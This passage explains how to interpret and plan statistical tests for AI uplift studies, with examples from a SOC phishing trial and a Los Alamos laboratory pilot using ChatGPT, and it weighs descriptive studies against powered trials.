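A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the assistant makes no useful difference or that the trial was too small to show one. The confidence interval helps to distinguish between them, provided the researchers have decided in advance how large a gain would matter. In the earlier purchase example, the assistant cost 100 hours of analysts' time per 1,000 alerts, so it had to save 6 minutes on each to pay for itself. Four possible results would lead to different conclusions:

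| Estimated saving (95% interval) | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (−2 to 4) | No | Too small to pay for itself |
| 5 minutes (−3 to 13) | No | Undecided |
| 3 minutes (1 to 5) | Yes | Real, but too small to pay for itself |
| 9 minutes (7 to 11) | Yes | Worth buying |

The first two are both "no significant difference", but only the first is a reason to reject the product.

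Researchers need an equivalence test to claim that two ways of working are equally good. They choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would ignore, and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. A 90% interval corresponds to a separate 5% test at each end of the margin. If researchers only need to rule out harm, they use a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the interval stay above the lower end of the margin.

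In the phishing trial, the estimated 4-point drop in recall with the less accurate agent wasn't statistically significant, and Bono concluded that the productivity gains seemed to come without any loss of protection. But the P value implies a 90% interval of roughly −14 to +6 points, so the trial is consistent both with no loss and with missing an additional one in seven attacks.

Ruling out a loss of more than 3 points, the margin Bono gave as an example, would take around 2,500 analysts in two groups, if the true difference is zero and everything else stays the same. A margin of 10 points would take only about 230, but a SOC may not be willing to ignore a loss of that size. More attacks per analyst would also reduce the number of analysts needed, since each queue contained only five.

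The laboratory trial is a better example of how to report a null result. Hong and colleagues published the interval, called the trial underpowered and stated which gains remained plausible. They also pooled the tasks in a model built after the trial and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, AI is unlikely to multiply success by more than 2.6, but the estimate doesn't establish that AI helped.

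McCaslin and colleagues ask reports of uplift studies to state clearly what the study does and doesn't have the power to show. For the first row of the table, that could read:

> Assigning the assistant to analysts saved an estimated 1 minute per alert (95% confidence interval −2 to 4). The trial had 80% power to detect a saving of 4.3 minutes. The result rules out the 6-minute saving needed to cover the assistant's cost, but not a saving of up to 4 minutes.

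### The case for describing behaviour instead

Some researchers think that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory had to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT and the internet completed all three days' work on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. With two attempts allowed, four in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet-only group completed it.

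With five people in each group, the success counts would have to differ by at least four to be significant at the 5% level. Romero-Severson and colleagues knew the pilot was too small for formal hypothesis tests. They also argue that such tests do not make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They see no regulatory or design decision that currently depends on a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how the AI changes what they do.

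In their early sessions, an AI system with video and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Volunteers who used the later, text-based version said that its long answers slowed them down. A success rate would not have revealed either problem, but a developer could act on both after watching a handful of people.

The argument against testing is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them or use a pre-test, and random assignment is designed to handle this variation. Defenders do face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign a contract. A SOC can't use a description of how five analysts work with an assistant to determine whether it will save 6 minutes per alert. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal, and that future work needs more participants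 to measure the size of the uplift.

The sample size for a descriptive study depends on how rare a problem the study should detect. If an assistant seriously misleads one analyst in 20, the chance of observing this at least once is 64% with 20 analysts and 95% with 59. A descriptive study suits a new product whose faults are still unknown, or a job such as DNA order review, where a company may have only a few specialists. It also suits the pilot before a larger trial, when the team is still learning which tools people use and where the tasks confuse them. Once someone has to decide whether the gain is worth the price, the trial needs enough people to estimate that gain, and the team can still collect screen recordings and interviews.
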